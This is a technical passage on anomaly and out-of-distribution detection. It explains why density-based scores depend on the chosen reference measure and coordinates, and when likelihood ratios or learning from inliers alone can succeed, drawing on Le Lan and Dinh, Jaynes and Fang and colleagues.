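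Minimum volume sets are, in general, the upper level sets of p. For a normal distribution they are ellipsoids, and for a mixture of two normal distributions they can consist of two separate pieces. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) studies how to estimate them from data.

To see why, let L be the set where p is at least λ, and let G be any other set with the same share of the inliers. The part of L outside G and the part of G outside L then hold equal shares of the inliers; call that share m. The density is at least λ in the part of L outside G, so that part has volume at most m/λ, and the density is below λ in the part of G outside L, so that part has volume at least m/λ. The rest of each set is their overlap, so the volume of L is at most that of G.

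If p is constant over some region, a minimum-volume set may include only part of it. Different parts can work equally well, just as the Neyman-Pearson lemma allows different ways of classifying tied inputs.

The sets for different shares of inliers can be nested inside one another, so they can be used to rank inputs. For each input, Scott and Kolaczyk find the smallest set that contains it and compute the share of inliers outside that set. This share is near 1 for an input deep in the data and near 0 for one in the sparsest part. It is a p-value, so flagging every input with a value of at most 0.05 gives a false-positive rate of 5%. It ranks inputs exactly as the density p does, but is easier to interpret than the raw density.

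A fixed density cutoff has another drawback when the density is relative to a uniform distribution on B. Doubling the volume of B doubles this relative density everywhere, so the same cutoff accepts more inputs, while the smallest set that holds 95% of the inliers doesn't change. Scott and Nowak regard this as a reason to specify the share of inliers instead of the density level, since there is usually no principled choice of B.

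### Mass-volume curves and the size of the region

*Scoring Anomalies* (Clémençon and Jakubowicz, 2013) introduced the mass-volume curve to judge a score's entire ranking. For each share of the inliers, called the mass, the curve plots the volume of the region that the score accepts to keep that share. Lower curves are better. *Mass volume curves and anomaly ranking* (Clémençon and Thomas, 2018) proves that the density and its increasing transformations have the lowest curve at every mass, provided that the density is bounded and has no flat parts.

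Clémençon and Robbiano give a practical reason to judge a whole ranking. Analysts who monitor aircraft can't look at hundreds of thousands of flights, so they examine the ten most abnormal first, then the next ten, and stop when they run out of time. A single minimum-volume set would only divide the flights into two groups, without ordering those within each group.

When B contains the inliers, a mass-volume curve holds the same information as a ROC curve against uniform outliers. A detector that keeps a mass m in a volume v has a false-positive rate of 1 − m and a true-positive rate of 1 − v/V, so dividing the volumes by V and rotating the plot by 180 degrees gives the ROC curve. Clémençon and Robbiano treat the inliers as the positive class, so their two curves are mirror images in the diagonal. If the inliers occupy only part of B, the detector can flag everything in the empty part without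 false alarms, and the ROC curve starts at a height equal to that part's share of the volume.

The best mass-volume curve is convex, and its slope is one over the density at the edge of the accepted set. For a standard normal distribution, the smallest set containing half the mass is an interval of length 1.35. Including another 1% of the inliers lengthens it by about 0.03. At 95% of the mass, the interval has length 3.92, and including another 1% lengthens it by roughly 0.17 or a little more, because inliers are sparser near its ends.

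These lengths don't depend on B, but the share of outliers caught does. The table shows the likelihood score for standard normal inliers, with outliers uniform on one of two intervals.

| False-positive rate | Length accepted | Outliers caught, −5 to 5 | Outliers caught, −50 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 87% | 99% |
| 10% | 3.29 | 67% | 97% |
| 5% | 3.92 | 61% | 96% |
| 1% | 5.15 | 48% | 95% |

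The AUC is 0.84 on the shorter interval and 0.98 on the longer one, although the detector, thresholds and false alarms are the same in both columns. The AUC is higher on the longer interval only because most of its outliers are far from the data, where they are easy to detect.

A short formula gives the AUC for any region that contains the inliers. An inlier X outranks an outlier when the outlier lands where p is higher than p(X), and for uniform outliers the chance of that is the volume of this higher-density region divided by V. Averaging over the inliers gives

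AUC = 1 − A/V,

where A is the average volume of the region in which p exceeds p(X), with half the volume of any tied region added. It is also the area under the best mass-volume curve. For a standard normal distribution the region is an interval of length 2|X|, so A is about 1.6. Dividing by interval lengths of 10 and 100 gives shortfalls from 1 of 0.16 and 0.016.

When p is known, the AUC describes how concentrated the inliers are within B, and Clémençon and Robbiano propose reading it as a measure of how much the data distribution differs from a uniform one. But enlarging B can push the AUC arbitrarily close to 1.

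In many dimensions, modestly enlarging the region that the outliers fill can raise the AUC greatly. Stretching a box by a factor of 5 along each of 10 axes multiplies its volume by 5^10, or nearly 10 million. For standard normal inliers in 10 dimensions, the likelihood score has an AUC of 0.037 when the outliers' coordinates run from −1 to 1, and about 0.9999 when they run from −5 to 5. Two AUCs measured against uniform noise are therefore comparable only if the noise fills the same region.

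## The reference measure and the choice of coordinates

Enlarging the region that uniform outliers fill changes the likelihood score's AUC but not how the score ranks points. Changing how we measure volume can also change the ranking, and therefore the kind of outlier the score detects best.

### Density relative to a measure

A reference measure μ gives every set of inputs a size. On a line it is usually length, in higher dimensions it is volume, and for a list of items it can be a count. The distribution P has density p relative to μ if, for every set A,

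P(A) = ∫_A p dμ.

The density is usually written p = dP/dμ. If a new reference measure doubles the size of every small set around x, the density at x halves, even though the inlier distribution P is unchanged.

Outliers are uniform in μ on a region B if Q(A) = μ(A)/μ(B) for every set A inside B. Their density relative to μ is then the constant 1/μ(B) on B, so the proof for ordinary volume applies unchanged. If B contains the inliers, a threshold on dP/dμ is therefore a likelihood-ratio test against outliers that are uniform in μ. Since every density is defined relative to some measure, the choice of measure determines which outliers the score detects best.

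Steinwart and colleagues wrote that the reference distribution and the density level together model the anomalies. They pointed out that mixtures of normal distributions, kernel density estimates and nearest-neighbor estimates all assume a uniform reference, so the user can choose only the level. Their own method accepts any reference distribution the user can sample from, even if its formula is unknown.

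The four-cell example shows how much this choice matters. Earlier, the cells had equal volumes. Suppose instead that cell 1 takes up 0.7 of the total volume and the other three take up 0.1 each.

| Cell | Inliers | Density with equal volumes | New volume | Density with new volumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
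| 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The order from sparsest to densest was 4, 3, 2, 1 and is now 4, 1, 3, 2, the same order that the likelihood ratio gave for the concentrated outliers. Those outliers put 70% of their probability in cell 1 and 10% in each of the others, so they are uniform by the new volumes. Against them, the likelihood score's AUC rises from 0.425 to 0.64, the best possible. Against outliers that are equally common in all four cells, it falls from 0.69 to 0.55. The inliers' shares are the same under both sets of volumes, so they give no reason to prefer either set.

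### How a change of coordinates alters the density

Most people choose a reference measure implicitly, by choosing coordinates, such as seconds or the logarithm of seconds, and then using ordinary volume in those coordinates.

Let f be an invertible, differentiable map that turns each input x into a new description z = f(x). Let J(x) be the factor by which f enlarges a very small volume around x, which is the absolute value of the determinant of f's partial derivatives. The density in the new coordinates is

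p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / J(x).

A change of coordinates multiplies the volume of a small box around x by J(x) but leaves the share of inliers in it the same. Density therefore falls where the map spreads points out and rises where it pushes them together.

If f is linear, J is the same everywhere and the ranking stays the same. This covers switching from meters to centimeters, as well as subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A nonlinear map can reorder the inputs.

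Suppose the inliers are waiting times with the exponential density e^(−x). The density is 0.990 at x = 0.01 and 0.050 at x = 3, so the likelihood score ranks 3 as more outlier-like. If we instead record the logarithm of each time, the map z = ln x has J(x) = 1/x, so the new density is x·e^(−x). This is 0.0099 at x = 0.01 and 0.149 at x = 3, so 0.01 now ranks as more outlier-like. On the logarithmic scale, the stretch from 0.001 to 0.01 is as long as the stretch from 1 to 10, but far fewer inliers fall in the first.

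The next table gives the AUC of each score against outliers uniform in x and against outliers uniform in ln x.

| Outliers | Score from the density of x | Score from the density of ln x |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in x, from 0 to 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Uniform in ln x, with x from 0.001 to 10 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

Each score has the higher AUC against outliers that are uniform in its own coordinate. (About 0.1% of the inliers are below 0.001, which can lower the second score's AUC by at most 0.001.) The density of x does worse than guessing in the second row because most of that row's outliers are very short times, where that density is highest.

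Switching from Cartesian to polar coordinates has an even larger effect in many dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, do this for normally distributed data, describing each point by its distance from the origin and a set of angles. In D dimensions, this multiplies the density at distance r by r^(D−1) and by a factor that depends on the angles. For the standard normal distribution in 1000 dimensions, the density at the origin drops from the maximum to zero, and the peak moves to the thin shell that holds almost all samples.

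### How far the ranking can move

Le Lan and Dinh start from an analogy with classification. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone compresses or encrypts the file, so with unlimited data, a good classifier should reach the same answer from any invertible recoding of its inputs. They propose that, given unlimited data and model capacity, a detection method should likewise flag the same inputs after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. Density scores violate this principle even when the density is exactly right.

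We can choose coordinates in which the inliers are uniform. In one dimension, we replace each x with F(x), the share of inliers below it. For an inlier, F(x) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In several dimensions, we do this for the first coordinate, then replace the second with the share of inliers that have a smaller second coordinate, among those with the same first coordinate, and so on. If the inlier density p is positive on a convex region and zero elsewhere, this gives a continuous, invertible map onto a cube. The map scales volume near x by J(x) = p(x), so the inlier density in the new coordinates is p(x)/J(x) = 1 everywhere on the cube.

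In the waiting-time example, this map sends 0.01 to about 0.010 and 3 to about 0.950, and both points have density 1. The likelihood score is now the same for every input in the cube, so its AUC is 0.5 whatever the outliers are. The optimality result still holds but is now trivial, because outliers that are uniform in these coordinates have the same distribution as the inliers, so no detector can tell them apart.

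Le Lan and Dinh's Proposition 1 goes further. Take any continuous function s on the region that never falls below some positive number. Then some continuous, invertible map makes the density of the inliers equal to s(x) at every point. The construction changes only the last coordinate, which becomes

z_D = ∫ p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt,

with the integral running from a fixed starting point up to x_D. The volume factor is p(x)/s(x), and dividing p(x) by it leaves s(x). The function s doesn't have to integrate to 1 over the original region, because the map also changes the region's total volume.

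For example, Le Lan and Dinh choose a ball of ordinary inputs that holds less than half of the inliers. They set s to 0.1 inside the ball and 1 outside, or use a smooth approximation. In the new coordinates, a density score flags the inputs in the ball first.

Outliers that are uniform in the new coordinates have a density proportional to p/s in the original ones. Their likelihood ratio to p is proportional to 1/s, so ranking by low s is optimal against them. Proposition 1 therefore implies that every ranking of this kind is optimal for some outlier distribution.

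Requiring the data to follow a standard distribution does not remove the dependence on coordinates in two or more dimensions. Many generative models learn a representation in which the data should follow a standard normal distribution. But by Proposition 2, for any two points in the interior of a convex region where p is positive, there is a continuous, invertible map that swaps them and leaves the distribution of the inliers unchanged. Each point then has the density that the other had before.

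The proof has four steps:

1. Map the inliers to a uniform distribution on a cube.
2. Stretch the cube linearly until it contains a ball that is centered midway between the two points and includes both.
3. Rotate the inside of the ball, by half a turn at the distance of the two points and by less and less towards the edge, where the rotation stops. This swaps the points and preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform.
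4. Undo the first two steps.

Such a rotation is impossible in one dimension, where the only continuous changes of coordinates that preserve the distribution are the identity and the map that reverses the order of the quantiles.

Proposition 2 also shows how restrictive the invariance principle is. Suppose a detector is given only the inlier distribution. The swap leaves that distribution unchanged, so the detector must flag the same set before and after. The principle also requires the flagged set to move with the map, so if the set contains one of the two swapped points, it must contain the other. This holds for any two interior points, so a detector that satisfies the principle must flag all of the interior or none of it. In two or more dimensions, every useful detector trained only on inliers therefore violates the principle, whether or not it uses a density. It needs a measure, or a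 model of the outliers, from outside the inlier distribution.

### The pixel example

Maps that swap two chosen points are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely redesign features to fool a detector. They are concerned about input formats that arose for other reasons. For example, manufacturers tuned film and image sensors to reproduce a reference photograph, the "Shirley card", and software later changes an image's contrast range and size. These choices affect the coordinates, but nobody made them so that volume in those coordinates would describe outliers.

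To show how this can conflict with human judgment, they generated 15,625 pixels, each with three color values, and arranged them in a square. Nearly all the pixels are close to black, with every value between 0 and 10. About one in 1,000 is white, with values between 255 and 256, and one in 10,000 is dark gray, with values between 10 and 11. Most people looking at the square would pick out the white dots.

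The black pixels occupy a cube with sides of length 10 and a volume of 1,000, while the white pixels occupy a cube of volume 1. There are about 1,000 times as many black pixels as white ones, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. The gray pixels also occupy a volume of 1, but their density is 0.0001. A likelihood score therefore flags the gray pixels, which a viewer would barely notice, and gives the white and black pixels about the same score.

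The likelihood score accounts for volume correctly. If outliers were spread evenly over the three cubes, only about one in 1,000 would be white, the same as among the inliers, so whiteness would be no evidence of an outlier. A viewer who picks the white dots is using a different measure, which assigns more volume to shades that look more different.

### Why the likelihood ratio doesn't change

A change of coordinates divides the density of the inliers at x by J(x). It also divides the density of the outliers by J(x), so

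q_Z(f(x)) / p_Z(f(x)) = [q_X(x)/J(x)] / [p_X(x)/J(x)] = q_X(x)/p_X(x).

The same cancellation occurs when the reference measure changes but the coordinates stay fixed. The likelihood ratio compares the probability that an outlier lands in a small set with the probability that an inlier does, so the set's size under the reference measure cancels.

Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, tested this for particle physics, where researchers look for unknown particles among ordinary collisions. In their simple test, the data had two coordinates, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for inliers and 1 for outliers. They trained a normalizing flow, which is a neural network that estimates density, and an autoencoder, which compresses each input and scores it by how badly the reconstruction fits. The third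 detector was a classifier that learned to separate pure inliers from a sample in which 10% were outliers, so its score approximated an increasing function of the likelihood ratio.

They then retrained the detectors in two new coordinate systems. The first replaced each coordinate x with the share of inliers below x, which makes the inliers uniform. The second used tanh(x + 2), which squeezes large values together. The flow and the autoencoder both did reasonably well in the original coordinates, but they failed to find the outliers in the first new system and ranked outliers below inliers in the second. The classifier did equally well in all three systems.

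Exact densities behave the same way, so poor training isn't the explanation. With a single coordinate, the true inlier density gives an AUC of 0.64 in the original coordinate, 0.50 after the first change and about 0.25 after the second, while the likelihood ratio gives 0.76 in all three cases.

Kasieczka and colleagues chose these maps to be extreme. With realistic measurements from simulated collisions, the effect of changing coordinates was smaller but not negligible. They also note that the invariance holds only for the exact ratio, so a network that estimates the ratio from finite data may learn much better from well-scaled inputs.

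### Making the outliers uniform

Järve and colleagues hypothesize that a transformation of the space can always make the outliers uniform, but leave the question to future work. The hypothesis holds in the main case, because the same kind of map that makes inliers uniform can be built for the outliers instead.

Suppose q is known and positive on a convex region that contains the inliers. Build the map from Q, replacing each coordinate in turn by the share of outliers below it. Its volume factor is J(x) = q(x). In the new coordinates the outliers have density q/q = 1 on a cube, and the inliers have density

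p(x) / q(x).

The conjecture is therefore true here, and the likelihood score is optimal in the new coordinates. But a low density in those coordinates means a low p/q, that is, a high q/p, so the map has made the likelihood score equivalent to the likelihood ratio.

This doesn't solve the problem that q is unknown, because building the map requires q, and anyone who has both q and p can compute the ratio directly. Conversely, low density in the coordinates z = f(x) is the best score against outliers whose density in x is proportional to J(x). Choosing the coordinates therefore amounts to choosing q, except for the limits of the region. In the waiting-time example, taking logarithms amounts to assuming that outliers have a density proportional to 1/x.

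The conjecture fails if some outliers are identical. Suppose one in ten outliers is a completely black frame from a broken camera. An invertible map sends that frame to a single point, which still holds 10% of the outliers, but a uniform distribution on a region with positive volume gives each point probability zero. The remedy is to choose a different reference measure that gives the black frame a positive size.

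If some inliers fall outside the outliers' region, as with the small box in 10 dimensions, an invertible map can't change the fraction of inliers that do. But it can raise their density by compressing the space outside the box, so a suitable map could also make the likelihood score flag those inliers last.

Järve and colleagues want to apply the idea to features that a neural network has learned. The fact that a suitable map exists is no reason to expect a particular network to compute it. A classifier trained only on inliers receives no information about q. Different images can also have the same features, so the features aren't an invertible recoding of the images. Whether outliers are closer to uniform in feature space has to be tested experimentally.

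### Spaces without a natural uniform distribution

No distribution is uniform over the whole real line, because every interval of length 1 would need the same probability, and those probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity instead of 1. Length can still serve as the reference measure for defining a density. Menon and Williamson, in *A loss framework for calibrated anomaly detection*, allow any such measure when they estimate low-density regions. They note that the task amounts to separating the data from samples of a background distribution only when the measure has a finite total.

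A user with unbounded data can either cut the space off far from the inliers, as in the earlier examples with normal data, or squeeze the line into a finite interval. With the coordinate z = arctan x, for example, outliers can be uniform between −π/2 and π/2. In terms of x, they then follow a Cauchy distribution, which has a single peak at zero and very heavy tails. The density of standard normal inliers in z is the normal density in x multiplied by (1 + x²). This product is 0.40 at x = 0 and 0.48 at x = 1, so an input at the exact center of the data is scored as more outlier-like than one at x = 1, because Cauchy outliers are relatively common near the center.

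Data can also lie on a surface with no volume. Suppose all inliers lie on a circle in a plane. The circle has zero area, so the inliers have no density relative to area, but they do have one relative to length along the circle. Steinwart and colleagues handle such cases by taking the densities of both the data and the reference relative to an auxiliary distribution, such as an equal mixture of the two. The ratio of these densities doesn't depend on the choice of auxiliary distribution.

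Here that ratio is infinite on the circle and zero off it. A detector that flags everything off the circle catches practically all outliers that are uniform over an area, without any false alarms. But the ratio does not rank points on the circle. Finding outliers there requires a measure that gives the circle a positive size, such as length along the circle.

Real data usually have some noise around such a surface, which gives them an ordinary density again, but that density depends heavily on the amount of noise. Suppose the noise is normal and independent in 1000 directions perpendicular to the surface, and its standard deviation is 1% larger in one part of the surface than in another. If both parts are otherwise equally populated, the density on the surface is about 21,000 times lower in the noisier part (1.01 to the power 1000). A likelihood score would therefore rank points on the surface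 there as far more outlier-like.

For discrete data such as text, the natural reference measure is the counting measure. An item's density is then its probability, which doesn't change when items are relabeled, the discrete equivalent of changing coordinates. But someone still has to decide what counts as one item. If a detector treats "color" and "colour" as the same word, that word's probability is the sum of the two. Le Lan and Dinh mention several such choices, including how to split text into tokens, whether to reduce words to their dictionary forms, and which language to use.

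There are infinitely many finite strings, so they can't all be equally likely, just as no distribution is uniform over the whole real line. Limiting the length makes a uniform distribution possible, but most of its probability falls on the longest strings because there are so many more of them. With an alphabet of 27 symbols and a maximum length of 100, strings of exactly 100 symbols get about 96% of the probability. An alternative is to choose a length uniformly from those allowed, then choose uniformly among the strings of that length.

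These two choices can lead to opposite rankings. Suppose a language model gives a 10-symbol string a probability of 4^(−10) and a 20-symbol string 4^(−20). Relative to a plain count, the longer string is far less probable and so more outlier-like. If lengths are equally likely among the outliers, a particular string of n symbols has an outlier probability proportional to 27^(−n). The ratio p/q is then proportional to (27/4)^n, which is larger for the longer string and makes it less outlier-like.

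### Whether uniformity expresses ignorance

People often defend the uniform assumption by arguing that it adds no information, since we should treat all places alike if we have no idea where outliers occur. Steinwart and colleagues mention this intuition but don't endorse it as a rule.

The argument relies on the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named and criticized in the 1920s. Under this principle, alternatives are equally probable given what we know if we know of no reason to favor one over another. Each face of a die, for example, gets a probability of one sixth. Philosophers have worried that the principle is circular even in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains that when we have evidence about the outcomes, calling that evidence evenly balanced seems to presuppose that the outcomes are equally probable.

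Continuous quantities raise a more concrete difficulty, which the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1888. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle, and he gave three different answers.

- Fix one end of the chord and choose its direction uniformly. The chord is longer if it falls within the triangle's 60-degree corner, out of a possible 180 degrees, so the probability is 1/3.
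- Choose the distance from the center to the chord uniformly between zero and the radius. The chord is longer if this distance is under half the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint uniformly over the area of the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint lies in an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each answer comes from a uniform distribution, but in different coordinates. For a circle of radius 1, let r be the distance from the center to the chord. The density of r is constant in the second method and 2r in the third. In the first it is 2/(π√(1 − r²)), which is highest near the edge, where chords are short.

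The same choice arises when detecting outliers among chords of a unit circle, where the inliers have midpoints spread evenly over the circle's area. If the outliers' midpoints are uniform in their distance r from the center, the likelihood ratio of outliers to inliers is 1/(2r), so the best detector flags the longest chords first and has an AUC of 2/3. If the outliers are drawn from a fixed end in a uniformly chosen direction, the best detector flags both the longest and the shortest chords before those in between. If the outliers' midpoints are uniform by area, the outliers have the same distribution as the inliers, and no detector can tell them apart. A user who knew nothing about the outliers would have no reason to pick one of these detectors over the others.

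Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, traces the paradox to the step from finite to continuous sets. Single points on a continuum can't all have the same positive probability. One can only give equal probabilities to sets of equal size, which requires a measure of size. The principle of indifference can turn a measure into a probability distribution, but it can't supply the measure. Shackel also expects that, for any number between 0 and 1, some measure would make that number the answer to Bertrand's question.

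*The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves a result of this kind. It takes indifference to require only that rotating the circle make no difference, and every answer from 0 to 1 is compatible with this requirement. Its conclusion is milder than Shackel's. It argues that the principle can narrow down the possible distributions, but that nobody should have expected it always to leave just one.

### The reply from symmetry

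The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to recover a unique answer by looking for changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he began with the requirement that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. A change of description that preserves the information should therefore not change the probabilities, and this constraint can determine the reference measure.

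The idea sometimes gives a definite measure for outliers. Suppose an outlier is a positive waiting time of unknown scale, so that seconds and minutes are equally good units. Then the range from 1 to 2 must have the same size as the range from 60 to 120. The measure that satisfies this condition for every change of unit is dx/x, which is uniform in ln x. If the zero point is arbitrary instead, as with a position along a line, the same reasoning gives ordinary length. Both measures have an infinite total, so one still has to choose limits for the range of outliers.

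Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, applied the method to Bertrand's chord problem. The problem doesn't specify the circle's size, position or orientation, so if it has an answer, the answer can't depend on them. Jaynes pictured long straws falling on a floor and asked which distribution of chords would look the same in every circle.

Because rotating the circle must not change the result, the density of midpoints per unit of area cannot depend on direction. Jaynes handled changes of size by comparing a circle with a smaller one inside it. The same straws must produce the same pattern in both, so the density must be proportional to r^(k−2) for some positive constant k. This excludes the answer 1/3 but allows 1/2 (with k = 1) and 1/4 (with k = 2). Requiring the same result when the circle is shifted sideways leaves only k = 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom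 straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle, and the lengths of 128 chords fitted the prediction closely.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that Jaynes' answer depended more on the straws than on the symmetries. Someone could instead throw darts, each with a straw that can turn around it. Wherever a dart lands inside the circle, they turn the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. If the circle moves a little, the dart still marks the same point on the floor, but the chord through it changes. Requiring that the shift make no difference now spreads the midpoints evenly over the circle's area, and the answer is 1/4. With a spinning needle that picks a point on the edge and then a direction, the same symmetries give 1/3. In Drory's view, the symmetries have no definite mathematical form until one specifies how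 the chords arise.

Jaynes also acknowledged that some problems might have too many symmetries for any distribution to satisfy. His example is a mixture of water and wine that is at least half wine. If the fraction of wine is uniform between 1/2 and 1, the probability that the mixture is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2. If the ratio of water to wine is uniform between 0 and 1, that probability is 1/3. The ratio of wine to water has no upper limit, so it can't be uniform.

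For most inputs to a detector, symmetry requirements still allow many different outlier distributions. For example, if the distribution must stay the same when images are shifted sideways or mirrored, the outliers could be uniform noise, natural-looking photographs of unfamiliar objects or many other kinds of image. The best scores for these distributions differ greatly.

Drory's point about procedure is more useful here, because the process that produces outliers, if known, can determine the reference measure. Suppose a pressure gauge has a known fault that makes it report a voltage drawn uniformly from its range. The best score for detecting the fault is then the density of normal readings with respect to voltage. If the gauge's software stores the logarithm of the voltage, a density fitted to the stored values ranks readings differently, and an engineer would have to convert it to a density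 with respect to voltage before using it as a score.

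## What remains of the guarantee when outliers are not uniform

If the outliers are not uniform, the likelihood score can be anywhere from the best possible to the worst possible, even when the reference measure is fixed and the detector has the exact inlier density p.

### When likelihood ranks inputs backwards

Suppose the inliers follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and the outliers are normal with the same center but t times the spread, where t is below 1. As in Zhang and Wischik's one-dimensional example, the likelihood score then ranks inputs in exactly the wrong order, and no score does worse.

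In one dimension, the AUC is 0.295 for t = 0.5. For t = 0.9 it is 0.47, close to guessing, because the two distributions are so similar. But the same 10% shrinkage gives an AUC of 0.37 in 10 dimensions and about 0.15 in 100 dimensions.

Zhang and Wischik's calculation helps explain why dimension matters. In one dimension, the average log-likelihood of the outliers exceeds that of the inliers by (1 − t²)/2. Each further dimension adds the same amount, so for t = 0.9 the gap in 100 dimensions is 9.5, while the inliers' log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of only about 7. The gap grows in proportion to d but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d, so in many dimensions even a slight shrinkage gives most outliers a higher likelihood than most inliers.

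Reversing the score would fix this case but make detection worse in others. The table shows the share of outliers that three rules catch in 100 dimensions when the outliers' spread is 10% smaller or 10% larger than the inliers'. Each rule has a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Rule | Narrower outliers (t = 0.9) | Wider outliers (t = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag low likelihood | 0.05% | 40% |
| Flag high likelihood | 41% | 0.2% |
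| Flag both extremes, 2.5% of inliers each | 29% | 30% |

The two-sided rule is never the best of the three, but it works in both cases. Tests of "typicality" use this idea, flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. But all three rules depend on x only through p(x), and no such rule can detect outliers whose likelihoods have the same distribution as the inliers'.

### Outliers with the same likelihoods as inliers

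If p(x) has the same distribution among outliers as among inliers, every threshold flags the same fraction of outliers as of inliers. The ROC curve of the likelihood score is then the diagonal, and its AUC is one half. This happens when Q differs from P only in how it distributes probability within each level set of p.

For example, suppose the inliers follow a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, and the outliers follow the same distribution restricted to the half-plane where the first coordinate is positive. The level sets of the inlier density are circles, and distance from the center has the same distribution in both groups, so likelihood can't separate them. The ratio of outlier density to inlier density is 2 in that half-plane and 0 in the other. A detector that flags the whole half-plane catches every outlier at a false-positive rate of 50%, and the best possible AUC is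 0.75.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, give a more extreme example. They take draws from the same normal distribution and move each one along its circle until its two coordinates are equal. These outliers all lie on a diagonal line, which has no area, so practically no inlier falls on it. A detector that flags the points on the line is perfect, but the likelihood score has an AUC of 0.5.

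The same construction works for discrete data. If P gives every item in a group equal probability, an outlier distribution can put the group's total probability on one of them without changing the distribution of p(x). Zhang and colleagues point out that typicality tests can't detect such outliers either.

### Every score fails against some outliers

Their main theoretical result extends this to any score that a detector computes from a single input, including scores that use the exact inlier density. It requires that, for a non-negligible share of the inliers, inputs with the same score can still differ. Then there is an outlier distribution Q, different from the inlier distribution P, for which the true-positive rate equals the false-positive rate at every threshold. They construct Q by keeping the distribution of the score under P and changing how the inputs with a given score are distributed.

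The result shows that every score fails for some outlier distribution Q, but another score may still work well for that Q. In the half-plane example, the first coordinate alone is an optimal score.

The theorem does not apply to a score that gives every input a different value, such as s(x) = x for numbers on a line. But such a score can still do worse than guessing, for instance when all the outliers are small numbers.

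The definition of AUC shows why this problem is unavoidable. For any score, let u(x) be the share of inliers that score below x, plus half the share that tie with it. Then

AUC = average of u(x) over the outliers.

The average of u over the inliers is always one half, because each of two randomly drawn inliers is equally likely to score higher. A new score can therefore raise u for some inliers only by lowering it for others. If one score is at least as good as another against every Q, the two have the same u for almost all inliers.

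By the same argument, the worst outliers for a given score are those where u is lowest. For the likelihood score, these lie around the peak of p. Gains come without a loss elsewhere only at inputs where p is zero.

### Outliers where inliers never occur

The exact likelihood score has an AUC of 1 whenever all the outliers fall where p is zero, however they are distributed there. This guarantee also holds in any coordinates. As Zhang and colleagues note in response to Le Lan and Dinh, a change of coordinates can't move a point from outside the inliers' region to inside the transformed version of that region.

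They think the inlier and outlier distributions in image benchmarks are usually disjoint. Nobody would expect the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 to produce an image of a house number, so they attribute the poor results of likelihood scores on such pairs of datasets to errors in the estimated density. They acknowledge that nobody can test whether the distributions are disjoint.

When inliers and outliers overlap, no detector is perfect, and the exact p is not necessarily the best density to use. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on images. Their inliers were samples from Glow, a normalizing flow pretrained on CIFAR-10, so they could compute p exactly for any image. They then trained a second Glow model on 40,000 of these samples for only 50 epochs (passes through the data). The outliers were photographs of celebrities' faces.

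The partly trained model had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the exact density, even though it described the inliers less accurately. Its errors lowered the density of the faces more than that of the inliers. The difference is small and comes from one pair of distributions, but it shows that a more accurate density does not always detect outliers better.

### Learning from inliers alone

When outliers never overlap with the inliers, a detector that knows the exact density can identify them perfectly. But a detector that has to learn from a finite sample of inliers may not be able to, even with an unlimited choice of methods.

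Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when such learning is possible. They consider a collection of possible pairs P and Q, and a class of detectors to choose from. Learning is possible if a single algorithm, given only inliers, approaches the performance of the best detector in the class for every pair. The gap must shrink to zero as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for all pairs. Their 2022 conference paper measured this gap by classification error, and the 2024 version adds AUC.

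If the collection contains all possible pairs, learning in terms of AUC is impossible for any class with two scores that rank some two inputs in opposite orders. For example, suppose inliers are heads or tails with equal probability, and outliers are either always heads or always tails. The best AUC is 0.75 in both cases, but reaching it requires ranking heads first in one case and tails first in the other. The inliers have the same distribution in both cases, so no number of them can show which case applies. Whatever the algorithm does, its AUCs in the two cases add up to 1, so in one of them it falls at least 0.25 short of the best.

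Restricting the collection to pairs that never overlap removes this example, but Fang and colleagues show that learning can still fail. Their result uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can divide into two groups in every possible way. No algorithm can learn all the non-overlapping pairs if there are enough possible inputs and the class of scores has a finite VC dimension and can rank any chosen input as the most outlier-like. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, a finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible.

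The fully connected neural networks they study have a finite VC dimension. A sufficiently large network of this kind can learn all the non-overlapping pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible color images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per color, so a guarantee that relies on this number being finite has little bearing on realistic training sets.

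One of Fang and colleagues' positive results requires an equal mixture of inliers and outliers to have a density between 1/b and b, for some fixed b, with respect to a finite reference measure. The outliers' own density is then at most 2b, which limits how concentrated they can be. If the class of detectors also isn't too complex and contains a perfect detector for every pair of inlier and outlier distributions, learning is possible, and the shortfall shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the sample size.

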